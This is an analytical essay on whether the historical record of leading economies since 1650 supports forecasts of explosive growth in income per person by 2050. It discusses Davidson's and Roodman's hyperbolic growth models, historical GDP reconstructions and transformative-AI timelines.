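# Forecasting Growth per Person from the Record of Leading Economies since 1650: The Case For and Against Explosive Growth by 2050

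## What is being forecast, and why the record points two ways

Economists measure the size of an economy by its gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP per capita is GDP divided by population, and is the usual measure of average income. For most of history it hardly rose. In the United States it has risen by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, and by 2016 it was roughly fourteen times its 1870 level. Forecasts of its growth between now and 2050 depend a good deal on how much of the past the forecaster takes into account.

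Frontier economies, those with the highest technology and GDP per capita of their time, matter most for this question. Examples are Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth. A poorer country can grow very fast for a while by adopting methods that already exist elsewhere, as China did when its total output grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018. A frontier economy has far less to copy, so its growth per person is the nearest available measure of how quickly new technology raises income. Gross world product (GWP), by contrast, is the total output of all countries in a year. Since spending on output becomes somebody's income, GWP equals the world's population multiplied by the average income.

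### Growth rates and what they compound to

Growth is exponential when its percentage rate stays constant. Output then doubles at a fixed interval of ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where g is the yearly rate. This interval is 35 years at 2% growth a year and 2.6 years at 30%. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line and super-exponential growth curves upward.

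Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth in which the growth rate is proportional to a power of the level of output. For example, the growth rate might double every time output doubles. If the first doubling then takes 40 years, the next takes 20, then 10, then 5, and the total never exceeds 80 years. The formula therefore reaches infinite output 80 years from the start. No economy can do that, so a hyperbolic curve can at best describe a stretch of history that ends before then.

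In the literature on this question, explosive growth means growth of at least 30% a year. That is about ten times the recent growth rate of the world's total output, and fifteen times the 2% growth rate of frontier income per person.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Multiple from 2026 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 231 | 1.07 |
| 2% | 35 | 1.6 |
| 3% | 23 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 540 |

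An income of $80,000 in 2026 becomes about $129,000 by 2050 if it grows 2% a year, and about $43 million if it grows 30% a year. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2021) illustrated the higher rate by imagining familiar changes happening ten times as fast. The electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. Going from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983 to some 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021 would have taken four years.

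The economist Benjamin Jones, reviewing Davidson's work, found it very hard to imagine income per person growing at such a rate. Rounding the doubling time to 2.5 years, he calculated that people would be 1,000 times richer after 25 years. American income today is about 100 times the level below which people starve, so by his count the world would have to repeat all the gains of human history ten times over within a generation. Measured in doublings instead, a thousandfold rise is only one and a half times as large as a hundredfold one. That would still be more proportional progress in 25 years than in the whole of the past, and it would have to happen in an economy full of airports, power stations and trained pilots that cannot be replaced quickly.

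### One record, two readings

The same series can support both readings. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), the longer study that accompanies Davidson's post, plots American GDP per capita from several starting dates. The line bends upward from 1650, and it still does from 1800 because growth sped up during the nineteenth century and then held its new rate. From 1870 the line is straight, apart from some slackening after 2000. The early figures are rough, but the plots differ mainly in where they begin.

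The first reading is that growth of about 2% a year is the steady long-run rate for a frontier economy, so average income in 2050 will be about 1.6 times what it is in 2026. The second is that the long rise in the growth rate has paused and will resume. Income per person will then be growing much faster by 2050 than it ever has, and its growth will reach 30% a year around mid-century or some decades later. Davidson calls forecasts of the first kind the "standard story", a term he also applies to forecasts that growth will slow. His "explosive growth story" rests mainly on gross world product over the last 10,000 years, though he finds a similar acceleration in income per person in several rich countries.

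Growth must have accelerated, even if the early data are bad. Jones borrows the argument from the economist Lant Pritchett: people below a certain income cannot feed themselves, so no population can have lived below that floor for long. If American income is now 100 times the floor and rose about fourteenfold after 1870, then in 1870 it was about seven times the floor. Run 2% growth backward from there and average income falls to the floor in the 1770s. Growth at the modern rate must therefore be recent, and earlier growth must have been much slower. The argument does not show whether the rate climbed gradually or jumped once. This matters a great deal for extrapolation, because a process that raised growth gradually over centuries might continue, whereas a single jump gives much less reason to expect another.

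Even if growth did accelerate, the forecast depends on how the acceleration is measured. The world's total output grew at about 0.3% a year around 1400 and at about 3% soon after 1900. That is a tenfold increase, and another would bring growth to 30%. Jones objects that the ratio depends almost entirely on the starting figure. If early growth was 0.03%, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite and could justify a forecast of any rate. The difference stays at about three percentage points in each case. Measured that way, the record shows that growth can rise by three points, but it contains nothing like the rise of nearly thirty points needed to reach 30%.

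Davidson replied with an imaginary economist of 1600 who has seen growth rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and reasons, as Jones does, that precedent allows a further rise of at most about 0.3 percentage points. That economist would have ruled out modern growth rates. Davidson also proposed using a starting rate only if societies had sustained it through several doublings of output, which keeps the ratio from becoming arbitrarily large. The reply succeeds against anyone who dismisses 30% growth merely because it is unprecedented. It gives weaker support for using the ratio to forecast, especially for income per person, where the early growth rate was so close to zero that any ratio based on it is nearly arbitrary. Davidson's rule does not help much there, because income per person had scarcely doubled.

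In the *Most Important Century* series on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky grants that growth has been fairly steady for a few generations, but argues that it cannot continue at its present rate for another 10,000 years because the galaxy does not contain enough atoms. He says we should expect stagnation, explosion or collapse instead. This seems right over millennia, but it has almost no bearing on 2050, since another 24 years of 2% growth would leave income far below any physical ceiling.

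### Totals and averages, single years and decades

Much confusion comes from moving between total output and output per person as if a forecast of one were a forecast of the other. World output grows for several reasons at once, and for small rates the contributions add up:

growth of GWP ≈ growth of frontier income per person + catch-up growth + population growth

Here catch-up growth is the rate at which average world income gains on frontier income. The same total growth rate can come from very different components. Before the industrial revolution, better farming mostly fed more people, so total output could grow faster while the average person stayed about as poor. Davidson notes that GWP growth rose between 1900 and 1960 because poorer countries were catching up, while growth per person at the frontier stayed roughly constant. A forecaster in 1960 who inferred from rising GWP growth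 that American incomes would also grow faster would have been wrong.

Explosive growth at the frontier also doesn't imply explosive growth in world output. If a country with a quarter of the world's output begins to grow at 30% a year while the rest continues at 3%, world output grows by less than 10% in the first year. The world rate approaches 30% only as that country comes to produce most of the world's output. Growth in total output can also differ from growth per person. If extra output brings extra people, as it once did, output per person grows much more slowly than total output. If it brings extra machines, population need not change, and 30% growth in world output with 1% population growth implies growth per person of nearly 29%. That average doesn't show which countries receive the gains.

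"Explosive growth by 2050" also leaves unclear how long the growth must last. An economy that rebounds from a war or starts to export oil can grow 30% in a single year. If growth then returns to 2%, income remains about 27% above the path it would otherwise have followed. Ten years of 30% growth in a row multiply income nearly fourteenfold. Davidson uses both a one-year and a multi-year standard in the same study. He reports that a model of GWP built by his colleague David Roodman gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth. His own probabilities are for world output per person growing by more than 30% a year for more than ten years, beginning before 2100. Quoting one of these figures as support for the other confuses total output with output per person and ignores the difference in how long the growth must last.

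The 540-fold multiple in the table is for a still more demanding case, in which growth jumps to 30% immediately and stays there. If growth stays at 2% until 2040 and then jumps to 30%, income in 2050 is about 18 times its 2026 level. If the growth rate rises by a constant proportion each year, from 2% now to 30% in 2050, the multiple is only about ten. People who all forecast 30% growth in 2050 can therefore still differ greatly in the income they expect that year.

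### How the question entered AI forecasting

Economists had studied the long acceleration of growth for decades before anyone tied it to a threshold of 30%. The threshold came from an attempt to define a very large effect of artificial intelligence. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was choosing its priorities. Its headline definition was AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and it did not include a growth rate.

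In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the phrase took it to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences, which is a far smaller change. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history. The industrial revolution changed these measures far more than the Black Death or either world war did.

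A growth rate is harder to misread. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft on when transformative AI might arrive. She warned in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that its estimates were still in flux. In the draft, she defined transformative AI as AI that drives GWP to grow at about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the current pace. She explained in AXRP's podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that the definition was meant to pick out the impact on the world and stay neutral about the kind of system behind it. It would cover either a single program or a scattered process more like an industrial revolution, whether or not the machines had feelings.

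A threshold of this kind also let forecasters read a date off a projected growth curve. An early example, *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, found that GWP doubles in about three years around 2037 on the median path of Roodman's model. The same model's median date for a first year of growth above 30% is about six years later, partly because doubling in three years requires only 26% growth a year.

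Cotra's draft put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. By her definition, these were also forecasts about the world economy, and rather startling ones, so Davidson asked in 2021 whether economic history gives strong reason to reject them. He reasoned that if history showed that gross world product (GWP) would keep growing at about 3% a year until 2100, this would rule out transformative AI this century without any need to look at computers. That doesn't quite follow. Cotra's wording, as quoted in *How Roodman’s GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, assumes that the software is used wherever it would be profitable, but law or habit could keep capable software out of use while growth stayed at 3%.

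He concluded that history does not rule out explosive growth, though he thought it less likely than not this century. He set his threshold at 30%, the upper end of Cotra's range, and later discussion has largely kept it. He acknowledged that he preferred total world output to output per person partly because the total makes the strongest case for explosive growth. The record of frontier income per person gives weaker support, because its growth rate has been flat since about 1900.

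## Choosing the data: leading economies since 1650

No country has official statistics that fully cover its output before 1900. Economic historians have reconstructed every earlier figure for GDP per capita from wages, harvests, tax records and population counts. A forecaster who wants a series starting in 1650 has to join several of these reconstructions and decide which country's incomes to follow once the richest country falls behind.

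### How historians build the early figures

The usual starting point is the Maddison Project, which continues the work of the economist Angus Maddison. Its latest edition, the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023*, covers 169 countries and runs to 2022. According to the method note in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2025), Maddison's original dataset had 158 observations for the years before 1820, while the current one has almost 2,800 for the preindustrial period. These early observations come from few places. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* counts only 11 European countries with a Maddison Project figure for 1750.

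The compilers compare countries' incomes in a benchmark year, adjusting for price differences, and then work backward using each country's own growth rates. They express the result in 2011 international dollars, each of which buys what one dollar bought in the United States in 2011. Because the calculation runs backward, a mistake in the growth rate for any period shifts every earlier level. The levels also depend on the choice of benchmark. Bolt and van Zanden, who compile the database, concluded in a chapter for the OECD that Maddison's old 1990 benchmark still gave the most plausible history. The 2023 edition combines it with a 2011 benchmark and connects the two by adding a constant correction to each country's yearly growth between those dates, so growth in those 21 years can differ from the national accounts.

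For a few places and years, such as England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514, historians can estimate output directly from tax records. More often they estimate it indirectly. They use real wages to infer how much food people could buy, and therefore how much farmers produced, and they use the size of towns to infer the size of the rest of the economy. These estimates rise and fall with wages almost by construction, so they only weakly confirm conclusions historians have already drawn from wages.

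Britain has better data. In a book published in 2015, Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors estimated its output for each year from 1270 to 1870 by adding up separate estimates for agriculture, industry and services. *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1850* describes the same procedure for the later part of the period and finds long-run growth broadly in line with earlier estimates. The series covers England alone before 1700 and Great Britain afterwards. In the prices of 1700, output per head that year was £12.68 in England and £12.24 in Great Britain, so joining the two without correcting for the change in area would create a false drop of about 3.5%.

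If an estimate of income at the start of a period is wrong by a factor k, measured growth over the next T years is wrong by about ln(k)/T a year. A 20% error over 50 years changes measured growth by 0.36 of a percentage point a year, which is small compared with modern growth of 2% but larger than Britain's annual growth rate in the eighteenth century. Early income estimates can therefore be accurate enough to show that people were poor but too rough to show whether growth was speeding up from one half-century to the next.

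### Following the leader

Before Britain and the United States, the leader was Holland, the richest province of the Dutch Republic, which had the highest income per person in seventeenth-century Europe. The British rates in the table below come from Crafts and Mills (2017). *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* fitted straight trend lines to the Broadberry series and extended the series to 1913. The colonial growth rate comes from Lindert and Williamson (2014), *American Colonial Incomes, 1650-1774*. The dollar figure for 1650 is a Maddison Project estimate that the economist Pierre Lemieux cites on the website Econlib.

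| Economy | Period | Growth per person, % a year | Level at end of period | Source and price basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland | 1600–1800 | about 0 | no higher than in 1600 | Holland's historical national accounts, constant prices |
| England | 1270–1663 | 0.03 | 100 | Crafts and Mills, constant prices |
| England, then Britain | 1663–1707 | 0.84 | 145 | Crafts and Mills, constant prices |
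| Britain | 1707–1822 | 0.27 | 197 | Crafts and Mills, constant prices |
| Britain, then the United Kingdom | 1822–1913 | 1.03 | 504 | Crafts and Mills, constant prices |
| Future United States | 1650 | – | $897 | Maddison Project, 2011 international dollars |
| Thirteen American colonies | about 1650–1774 | about 0 | about the same as in 1650 | Lindert and Williamson, money incomes divided by the cost of basic goods |
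| United States | 1870–2016 | 1.8 | 14 times the 1870 level | Growth calculated from the fourteenfold rise, constant prices |

The British levels are calculated by compounding the trend growth rates, with 1663 set to 100. They leave out the rise in income after the Black Death of 1348. Levels for different countries are based on different prices, so only the growth rates are comparable.

A forecaster can turn these figures into a frontier series by following whichever country is richest at each date. Growth in that series is about zero while Holland leads, about 1% a year under nineteenth-century Britain and nearly 2% under the United States. Part of this apparent acceleration comes from changing countries, as when the United States overtook Britain. Maddison's original figures date that change to the early twentieth century. Capital as Power's *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates*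 points out that this conflicts with direct comparisons of the two countries' incomes and prices. The current database uses a comparison for 1907–1909 that puts American income 26% above British income, and projecting it backward gives equality in 1880. To build that lead in 28 years, American income had to grow about 0.8 of a percentage point a year faster than Britain's trend of 1.03%, or roughly 1.85%. A series that switches from Britain to the United States in 1880 therefore shows growth almost doubling, even if neither country's growth changed that year.

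Hindsight causes a different problem. Britain and the United States are in everyone's sample because they became rich. An observer choosing a country in 1650 would have chosen Holland, where income per person made no lasting gain for well over a century afterward. In the Broadberry estimates, Britain was a European laggard in the mid-sixteenth century and led the world by the mid-nineteenth. Some of its growth in between was catch-up, and a series that switches to Britain in 1700 because the industrial revolution would begin there counts that catch-up as progress at the frontier.

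One remedy is to follow the richest country until another passes it, a rule that someone could have applied at the time. *Seven Centuries of European Economic Growth and Decline* (Fouquet and Broadberry, 2015) makes this feasible for much of Europe by assembling annual figures for six countries. The rule has its own bias, because the country with the highest estimate is often one whose income historians have overestimated. If five countries had the same income and each estimate had an independent random error of about 20%, the highest estimate would exceed the true figure by about 23% on average. Since the errors are largest in the earliest data, the rule tends to overstate early income and therefore understate the growth that followed.

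A single country's series avoids these jumps but mixes frontier growth with catch-up. Britain stopped being the leader, and some of its growth after 1945 came from adopting methods already in use in America. The United States has been the frontier for most of the years since 1880, but its earlier record is a poor guide to frontier growth.

### American income in 1650

The American series before 1774 needs particular care because Davidson uses a chart of it, starting in 1650, as evidence of acceleration. The American figure of $897 a year, in 2011 prices, is about $2.46 a day. It would make the colonists poorer than people in what is now Switzerland in the year 1, for whom the same database gives $956. The database's method note does not explain how the American figure was derived. Its discussion of colonial incomes covers only settlers, not the indigenous population, who occupied most of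 the territory that later became the United States.

Lindert and Williamson reached a very different view of colonial America. They began with 1774, when the records are relatively good. They counted people by occupation, assigned each group its typical earnings, and added income from property, assuming a 6% return. They included enslaved people, counting as income only what their owners let them consume, and excluded Native Americans because so little evidence of how they lived survives. Enslaved people made up about 4% of the colonial population in 1650 and 21% in 1774, so changes in average income reflect the changing mix of people as well as changes in their incomes.

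To reach earlier dates, they carried the 1774 estimates backward. For New England, they held the mix of occupations fixed and assumed that free workers' earnings in every occupation moved with the few wages on record. New England was the only region with wage and property data going back to about 1650, and even there "about 1650" is an average of scattered observations from 1638 to 1662. They concluded that average colonial income hardly grew between 1650 and 1774, and that at dates from 1700 onward its purchasing power was 54–68% higher than that of average income in Britain. Maddison's earlier estimate for 1700 put American income at 42% of the British level, a ratio lower by a factor of almost four.

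Most of the American lead comes from the treatment of prices. Converted at the exchange rate, colonial incomes were only 7–13% higher between 1700 and 1770, and about equal in 1774. The rest of the lead depends on how much cheaper a small basket of food, fuel and household necessities was in America. Lindert and Williamson reasonably argue that comparing incomes in 1774 requires 1774 prices, whereas Maddison's levels rest on price comparisons from the late twentieth century. But colonial price data are uncertain. For the Chesapeake colonies around Virginia and Maryland, one series shows consumer prices rising 15% between 1675 and 1700, while another shows wholesale prices falling 14%. The choice of series changes estimated real income growth over those 25 years by more than a percentage point a year.

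Raising the 1650 figure strengthens the case for acceleration. If income in 1650 was twice $897, average growth from then until 1870 falls by about 0.3 of a percentage point a year, which sharpens the contrast with later growth. The higher figure also changes the shape of the acceleration. On Lindert and Williamson's estimates, income is flat for more than a century and turns upward at some point after 1774, which looks more like a single change of pace than a gradual build-up.

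Neither Maddison's estimates of early American income nor Lindert and Williamson's show how fast the technological frontier advanced. In Maddison's estimates, American income rose from 42% of British income in 1700 to 74% in 1820, so America was catching up by growing about half a percentage point a year faster than Britain. In Lindert and Williamson's estimates, the colonists were already ahead, probably because land was plentiful and necessities were cheap, and they lost that lead in the Revolution. A forecaster who wants to know how fast new technology raises income should give very little weight to American data from before about 1870.

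### When sustained growth began

Britain has a long enough record to date the start of growth, and two recent studies did so in different ways. Crafts and Mills took the Broadberry estimates as given and looked for changes in trend. Their model treats the logarithm of GDP per person as a series of straight lines, with temporary disturbances around them. The Black Death raised income per survivor by 36% but did not change its growth rate. The slope changes in 1663, 1707 and 1822. Growth is close to zero until 1663 and clearly positive afterwards, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.68–1.00% a year for 1663–1707, 0.21–0.33% for 1707–1822 and 0.97–1.09% after that.

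These intervals are narrower than the real uncertainty because they are calculated as if the break dates and the underlying data were correct. Crafts and Mills chose the dates by eye, guided by Broadberry's account of the period, and then confirmed that nearby dates fitted less well. When they instead used a smoothing method that lets the trend drift from year to year, the standard errors grew to about 0.8 of a percentage point, and no difference in growth between periods was statistically significant. Greasley, Madsen and Wohar had earlier allowed for exactly two breaks in a series running to 2011 and found them in 1582 and 1853.

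Growth also did not accelerate as steadily as the usual picture suggests. The rate fell by two thirds after 1707 and stayed low for more than a century. Treating 1663 to 1822 as one period, with average growth of 0.43% a year, hides this fall and makes the record seem to climb smoothly from 0.03% to 0.43% to 1.03%. Growth in industrial output per person did rise without a reversal, from 0.15% a year to 0.63% after 1663 and 1.62% after 1822, but industry was only part of the economy.

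Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, measured productivity, meaning the output that the quantities of labour, land and capital do not account for. They used wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series for England before 1800. In the simplest version of their model, with the amount of land fixed,

w = φ + a − αl

where w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, φ is a constant, and α is the percentage by which wages fall when the number of workers rises by 1%. Given a value for α, anyone can subtract the effect of population from the movement of wages and treat what remains as productivity.

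Between 1300 and 1450 repeated plague epidemics halved England's population, and wages rose. Population then recovered and wages fell again, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of workers would have earned more. During the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together, which means productivity was growing. Bouscasse and colleagues, using decade averages and a fuller model, estimate that productivity growth began in 1600. They put it at about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860, or roughly 0.2% and 0.5% a year.

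Bouscasse and colleagues kept the same starting date through successive drafts, but halved their estimate of early growth in about three and a half years. The first version had productivity growing 4% a decade between 1600 and 1810, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021). Their later draft (2023) had 3% until 1760 and 6% from 1770. The 2% figure appears in the revision of September 2024 and in their journal article (2025).

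They also disagree sharply with the economic historian Gregory Clark, whose series shows English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. In their series, it nearly doubles between 1500 and 1850. Clark calculated productivity from wages, rents and returns to capital, and he remarked that the swings in his series are inexplicable unless they are measurement error. Robert Allen separately estimated that farming productivity rose 162% over the same period, which makes Clark's finding of no growth hard to believe.

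The gap between the two starting dates, 1600 and 1663, is easier to explain. Productivity can rise without raising income per person if population grows fast enough. If α is one half, for example, productivity growth of 0.2% a year leaves wages unchanged when the number of workers grows by 0.4% a year. England's population was growing in the early seventeenth century, so better methods could have fed more people before they made the average person richer. The 1660s are the more relevant date for forecasting income per person, though 1600 may be more relevant to a theory of what started growth.

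The industrial revolution is also smaller in the productivity figures than in GDP. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth in output to steam power, which made energy, and so production, less dependent on land. When they leave that change out of the model, the jump in productivity growth around 1810 is much larger. Their estimate of zero growth before 1600 is also compatible with the tiny positive growth that Michael Kremer inferred from world population. A curve in which growth builds on itself needs early growth to be slightly above zero, and the English data are consistent with both that and no growth at all.

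### How the starting date changes the picture

Davidson's American chart loses its upward bend if it starts in 1870. Judging by eye, he found that the growth of England's total GDP was super-exponential from 1700 but not from 1800. The trends in Crafts and Mills explain the English result. Total output grew 0.60% a year until 1781 and about 2% a year afterwards, so any chart that starts in 1700 bends upward. Growth then peaked at about 2.3% in 1857 and declined, so a chart that starts in 1800 shows no lasting acceleration.

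Income per person turned upward in 1822, about 40 years after total output did, because population growth absorbed much of the early gain. From then until 1913 it followed a straight line. Crafts and Mills tried a curved trend for those years and found it fitted no better.

An upward bend is therefore weak evidence about what kind of process produced it. Suppose an economy grows at 0.3% a year for 150 years and at 2% for the next 150. A smooth curve fitted to all 300 years will bend upward, and a forecaster who extends it will predict that growth keeps rising. If the same forecaster uses only the last 150 years, they will find steady growth and predict 2%. The forecasts differ only because the first starts before the change in growth and the second starts after it.

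The frontier record offers limited evidence that growth rose gradually rather than in a few separate steps. British income per person grew at a constant rate from 1822 to 1913, and American income has grown at a nearly constant rate since 1870. The American rate is higher, but the comparison is between two countries. The best evidence for a gradual rise is the increase in American growth after 1800, but historians disagree about whether the United States was then catching up with Britain or losing an earlier lead. Davidson also notes that growth since 1870 has been less constant in England and Western Europe than in the United States. British growth rose again in the twentieth century, though partly because Britain was by then catching up.

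British data from 1700 and American data from 1870, fitted separately, are the most defensible choices for forecasting income per person in 2050. A spliced series is a useful check if the forecaster states when it switches countries and tests whether moving those dates changes the answer. Starting the British data in 1650 adds the burst of growth before 1707, which was followed by a century of much slower growth. The early record then looks less like a steady acceleration than it does when the data start in 1700.

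## Fitting a curve in which growth keeps rising

A forecast that growth will resume its long rise needs a rule for how fast growth will rise. The usual choice is the hyperbolic rule, on the reasoning that a bigger economy has more people and money to find new methods. The forecast then depends mostly on the acceleration exponent b, the percentage by which the growth rate rises when output rises by 1%.

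### From the exponent to a date

Let y be output, or income per person, and let g be its growth rate. The rule is

g = c·y^b

where c is a constant. Since y grows at the rate g, the growth rate itself grows at the rate b·g, which means that g rises by b·g² a year. The arithmetic becomes much simpler if one follows the reciprocal, 1/g, because it falls by exactly b every year, however fast the economy is growing:

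1/g after t years = 1/g today − b·t

At 2% growth the reciprocal is 50, at 30% it is 3.33, and at zero growth has become infinite. A hyperbolic forecast is therefore a countdown at a constant speed. Infinity lies 1/(b·g) years ahead, and growth reaches 30% after

(1/b) × (1/g − 1/0.30) years.

The formula assumes continuous compounding, but yearly compounding gives nearly the same answer. The table shows the formula's results for frontier income per person, starting from 2% growth in 2026.

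| b | Growth rate multiplies at each doubling of income by | Growth reaches 30% in | Infinity in | Income when growth reaches 30% (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2119 | 2126 | 225 |
| 1 | 2 | 2073 | 2076 | 15 |
| 1.94 | 3.8 | 2050 | 2052 | 4 |

For growth to reach 30% by 2050, its reciprocal has to fall by 46.7 in 24 years, which requires a b of about 1.94. Growth would then have to almost quadruple each time income doubled. A high exponent brings the date forward by making growth accelerate before income has risen very far, so income would be only about four times its 2026 level when growth reached 30%.

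Such a curve would be hard to recognise at first. With b at 1.94, growth is 2.4% in 2030, 3.3% in 2036, 4.4% in 2040 and still below 8% in 2045. A few years of ordinary growth therefore can't refute the forecast, though each year that growth stays at 2% delays the predicted date by a year if b stays the same.

The starting growth rate matters nearly as much as the exponent, b. Reaching 30% annual growth by 2050 requires a b of 2.6 if frontier income is now growing at 1.5% a year, but only 1.25 if it is growing at 3%.

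### The exponent in the leading economies

Two periods of growth are enough to estimate b. If growth averaged g₁ in the first and g₂ in the second, and income in the middle of each was y₁ and y₂, then

b = ln(g₂/g₁) / ln(y₂/y₁)

The next table does this for successive stretches of the frontier record. The British growth rates are the trends that Crafts and Mills estimated, and the third row assumes that American income caught up with British income in 1880.

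| Periods compared | Growth per person, % a year | Income multiplies by | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| England 1663–1707, Britain 1707–1822 | 0.84, then 0.27 | 1.4 | −3.3 |
| Britain 1707–1822, Britain 1822–1913 | 0.27, then 1.03 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Britain 1822–1880, United States 1880–2016 | 1.03, then 1.8 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| United States 1900–1950, United States after 1950 | 2.06, then 2.16 | 3.3 | 0.04 |

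The values in the last column go from strongly negative to strongly positive and then shrink towards zero, whereas they would be roughly equal if one hyperbolic curve described the whole record. The only value high enough for 30% growth by 2050 comes from the change of pace in 1822, which followed more than a century of unusually slow growth. Much of the 0.4 comes from the switch from one country to another. In the United States alone, over the best-measured century, b is about 0.04, and with that value growth would take more than a thousand years to reach 30%.

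Averaging over a long run reduces the noise of short periods, but the result depends on where the average starts. Comparing Britain in 1707–1822 with the United States after 1950 gives a b of about 0.8 and puts 30% growth at about 2084. Moving the first period back to 1663–1707, when English growth was faster, lowers b to about 0.3 and moves the date to around 2170. No theory of growth provides a basis for choosing between these starting periods.

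### Fitting world output

The case for a stable exponent is much stronger for the world's total output, and it began with studies of population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They evidently chose a Friday the 13th as a joke, but the curve did fit their data. Michael Kremer later estimated the exponent for a population series going back a million years, and got 1.22 in one version that stopped at 1960.

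These curves left out the accidents of history, or added them as an afterthought. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built them into the growth process itself. His equation for GWP, written Y, is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

Here dY is the change in output over an instant dt. The first term is the hyperbolic rule, with B as the acceleration exponent and s in place of c. The second is a steady loss or gain in proportion to output, such as the loss of skills and knowledge. In the last term, dW is a new random shock at each instant, and σ sets the typical size of the shocks. Later growth depends on the level of output, so an early plague or invention alters the path of output from then on. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's (2020) plainer account of the same work, shows twenty simulated histories that all start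 from the output of 10,000 BCE. One takes off by 3000 BCE, and others still haven't by 5000 CE.

The form of the random term is convenient because it lets Roodman rewrite the equation in terms of X = Y^(−B), which is proportional to the reciprocal growth rate 1/g under the plain hyperbolic rule. Without shocks or losses, X falls in a straight line to zero, and with them it fluctuates as it falls. The mathematician William Feller had already studied equations of this kind, which financial economists also use, so Roodman could write down the exact probability of each recorded level of output given the one before, whether the gap was nine years or 5,000. He then chose the parameters that made the recorded history most probable. In tests on simulated histories with a known exponent, his estimates scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for the method Kremer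 had used.

The data start in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people, each living on $400 a year in 1990 prices, for a total output of $1.6 billion, and end in 2019 with output of $73.6 trillion. The early output figures mostly reflect population. Roodman took average incomes for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 from Angus Maddison and filled in the years between by assuming that income moved in step with population. His series therefore shows average income dipping between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death. For most of the twelve thousand years in the fit, the data thus show that population growth sped up but provide very little evidence about income per person.

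In Roodman's preferred version, the exponent is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Errors in the ancient figures make little difference. The median moved to 2050 when he cut the oldest values by almost two thirds and later ones by progressively less, and to 2043 when he raised them by a similar factor.

The fit also overwhelmingly rejects constant exponential growth, meaning a single underlying growth rate for the whole period since 10,000 BCE. This result is weaker than it sounds, because hardly anyone believes the rate was constant for that long. The more serious alternative is that growth changed pace a few separate times, and this test does not compare the hyperbolic curve with that.

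### How much depends on present growth

Modern data affect the result far more than ancient data. Roodman fitted four versions of the series, starting either a million years ago or in 10,000 BCE, and using either every year after 1950 or only one year in ten. He mildly preferred the later start because it avoids the period before modern language. He also mildly preferred the ten-year spacing because yearly figures mix short-run ups and downs with long-run growth. The first two columns of results below are his, and the other two are calculated from his estimates using the formula for the 30% date.

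| Data | b | Median year of infinity | Growth in 2019 implied by the fit | Year of 30% growth, starting from 3% in 2026 with the same b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 4.9% | 2084 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 8.5% | 2074 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 4.4% | 2096 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 7.1% | 2080 |

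World output grew by 2.9% in 2019, and by an average of 3.6% a year over the previous nine years. All four fits imply faster growth, and the preferred one implies more than twice as much, because growth in the model depends only on the level of output. Roodman's projections start from the true output of 2019 but not the true growth rate. They in effect assume that growth jumps at once to the rate the long-run curve gives for an economy of that size.

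This jump accounts for most of the difference between an explosion before 2050 and one towards the end of the century. On the preferred curve, growth passes 30% around 2041, about six years before it becomes infinite. That is close to the median of 2043 that Davidson reports for the same model. If the exponent stays at 0.55, so that the acceleration is just as strong, but the curve starts from 3% growth in 2026, growth passes 30% in 2080. Seven of the extra years come from starting in 2026 instead of 2019, and nearly all the rest come from using the observed growth rate.

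For a forecast that ends in 2050, starting from the observed growth rate seems clearly better than Roodman's choice. Growth rates usually change slowly enough for the recent rate to be the best guide to the next few years. Davidson, considering only the two trends in the data, likewise gives more weight to steady growth for the near future, because its data are more recent and of higher quality, and more to acceleration over longer horizons. Roodman's choice has some merit, because if slow growth since the 1960s is a temporary departure from the long-run curve, a forecaster who starts from 3% treats it as permanent. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, and that nobody can tell whether this one is permanent or a pause of a century or so. But a pause that might last a century gives no reason to expect it to end immediately.

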